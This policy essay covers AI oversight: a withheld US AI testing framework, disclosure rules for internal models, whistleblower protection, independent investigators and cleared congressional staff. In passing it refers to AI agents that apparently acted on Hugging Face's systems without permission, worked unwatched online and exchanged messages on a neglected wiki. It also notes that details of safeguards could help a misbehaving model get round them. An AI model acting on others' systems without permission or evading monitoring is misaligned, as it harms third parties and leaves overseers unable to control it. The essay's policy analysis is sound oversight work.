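Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the Trump administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages of records, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged only "very partly" revealing. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents, but the government declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

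The government refused in a letter dated 30 October, which became news in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials claimed exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information, confidential business information and internal legal advice, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also said they could not release even part of a page. The lists of trusted partners may well deserve protection, but it is harder to believe that all seven pages describing a voluntary programme do.

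According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), some of the legal protections behind GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for AI companies, were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. Members therefore had to consider renewing protections for a programme whose terms the government had not published.

Congress has stronger powers to obtain documents than a nonprofit does. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, although the Justice Department applies this only to committees and their chairs and treats other members like ordinary applicants. A committee chair could therefore demand the framework and subpoena it if officials refused. Trahan could not do this because her party is in the minority until January 2027.

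### Disclosure about internal models

Charnock and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal for what developers should reveal about the models they use in-house. They cover four subjects:

- what the models can do, including scores on a few public tests of research and programming skill, and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to them;
- how staff use them, including how long they run without human direction and what proportion of their changes to the training process an expert reviews;
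- what safeguards the company uses and how it has tested them;
- who may use the models, which uses the company prohibits, and which kinds of behaviour it watches for.

Developers would update the test scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came first. The proposal also covers released models if a laboratory uses them for sensitive work such as AI research. This is sensible because a rule limited to unreleased models would not have covered GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack on Hugging Face.

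Companies have real reasons to object to disclosure. The share of computing that goes to internal research could reveal a company's strategy to its rivals, and a sudden rise might push them to speed up. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get round them. Difficult tests are expensive to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers could publish general summaries, delay some details, and give the sensitive material to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality. They admit that this would not protect a company whose practices turned out to be alarming, but exposing such practices is a good reason to require disclosure.

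Some of this disclosure already happens voluntarily. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results, including some that showed a large jump in hacking ability. Routine reporting should therefore add only a modest burden for the biggest companies.

The list would not have revealed the wiki, because it covers how a company handles incidents, not which incidents it has had. It could have helped earlier, because a committee would have known what to ask if it had read in April that OpenAI's agents worked for hours on the open internet with nobody watching live. But if the useful details had gone only to regulators, the committee would have received just a summary saying that the company used agents for research and monitored them.

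### Protection for whistleblowers

Many people inside OpenAI saw signs of trouble before any outsider could, so protecting employees who speak up would be one of the easiest remedies. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who came across the agents' messages while checking a training run might not qualify, and would have had trouble showing that messages on a neglected wiki pointed to a catastrophe. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, and strange behaviour by a model often breaks no law.

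Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a developer's employees, send the Under Secretary a confidential report. The Under Secretary would have to review the reports that developers submit but "may" review the public's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which covers the whole bill, lists no protection against dismissal, although the longer draft from which the bill came had included it. Without that protection or a required review, few employees will risk sending a report.

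Employers worry that disgruntled staff will leak trade secrets or raise false alarms. Protecting reports to a named authority, but not to the press, addresses most of the worry about leaks. False alarms would take up some of officials' time, but reports from engineers who have seen the records should be easier to check than complaints from strangers. The larger weakness is that protection does not prompt reports from people who, like most of He Jiankui's confidants, see no need to report what they know.

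### Investigators with a legal right of access

Outsiders investigated the attack on Hugging Face only as far as OpenAI allowed. METR says a full inquiry would need access to the models to try to reproduce the behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the means to search training data for similar incidents. To investigate further, researchers would retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

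The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, is the obvious precedent. It can subpoena records, it is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. It publishes its findings, so Congress can read them.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows why an investigative body's legal basis matters. The US government set it up in 2022 to study major hacks, but did so by executive order rather than statute and gave it no subpoena power. In its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft, the board bluntly criticized the company's failings. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

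The FRONTIER Act does not create such a board. Its verification organisations would have extensive access, but the developer would hire them, much as companies hire their financial auditors. The sponsors have tried to keep the verifiers independent by requiring licences, conflict-of-interest rules and an annual GAO report to Congress on their independence. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model and would have to send Congress any suspension order. Other findings would stay with the company and the Under Secretary, since the bill exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026).

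Statutory investigators would take up companies' time and see their most valuable secrets. A small government team would struggle to hire people with the right skills, because the companies pay far more. These are reasons to investigate only the worst cases, as METR also recommends, but not reasons to let the company under investigation decide which weeks of its records the investigators may see.

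Deciding which cases developers must report is difficult. Khan notes that Congress passed a cyber incident reporting law in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A broad definition would overwhelm a new office if companies had to send urgent reports on all the tens of thousands of odd episodes they were examining in September. Requiring immediate reports only when an agent acts on someone else's systems without permission, and quarterly totals of the rest, would have covered both the wiki and Hugging Face cases and kept the number of urgent reports manageable.

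Khan also warns against abolishing state laws before a federal replacement is working. The FRONTIER Act would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the states' powers ended on the day the bill became law, there might be no one entitled to receive incident reports for up to six months.

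### Security-cleared staff for legislatures

Legislators could use secret material if they had staff with security clearances. American intelligence committees already work this way, and the committees that oversee commerce and science could do the same for AI. A cleared adviser with a technical background could read the testing framework or an unredacted incident report and tell the committee's chair whether it justified a hearing. This would require a few salaries and a secure room, but no new law in the United States.

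Security clearance covers only classified information, but much of what AI companies want to protect is commercial. Companies would fear leaks because the US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. Committees could reduce this risk by reading sensitive records at the agency and taking no copies, as the FRONTIER Act already lets developers require of their auditors.

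Long familiarity with secrets can also lead a committee to take the industry's side, as happened with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Staff who serve for only a few years would be less likely to do so. They would also need a way to make their concerns public. A committee that relies on cleared staff should set a deadline for the agency to produce a text the public can read, to avoid a dispute like the one that delayed the Office of Technology Assessment's missile defence study.
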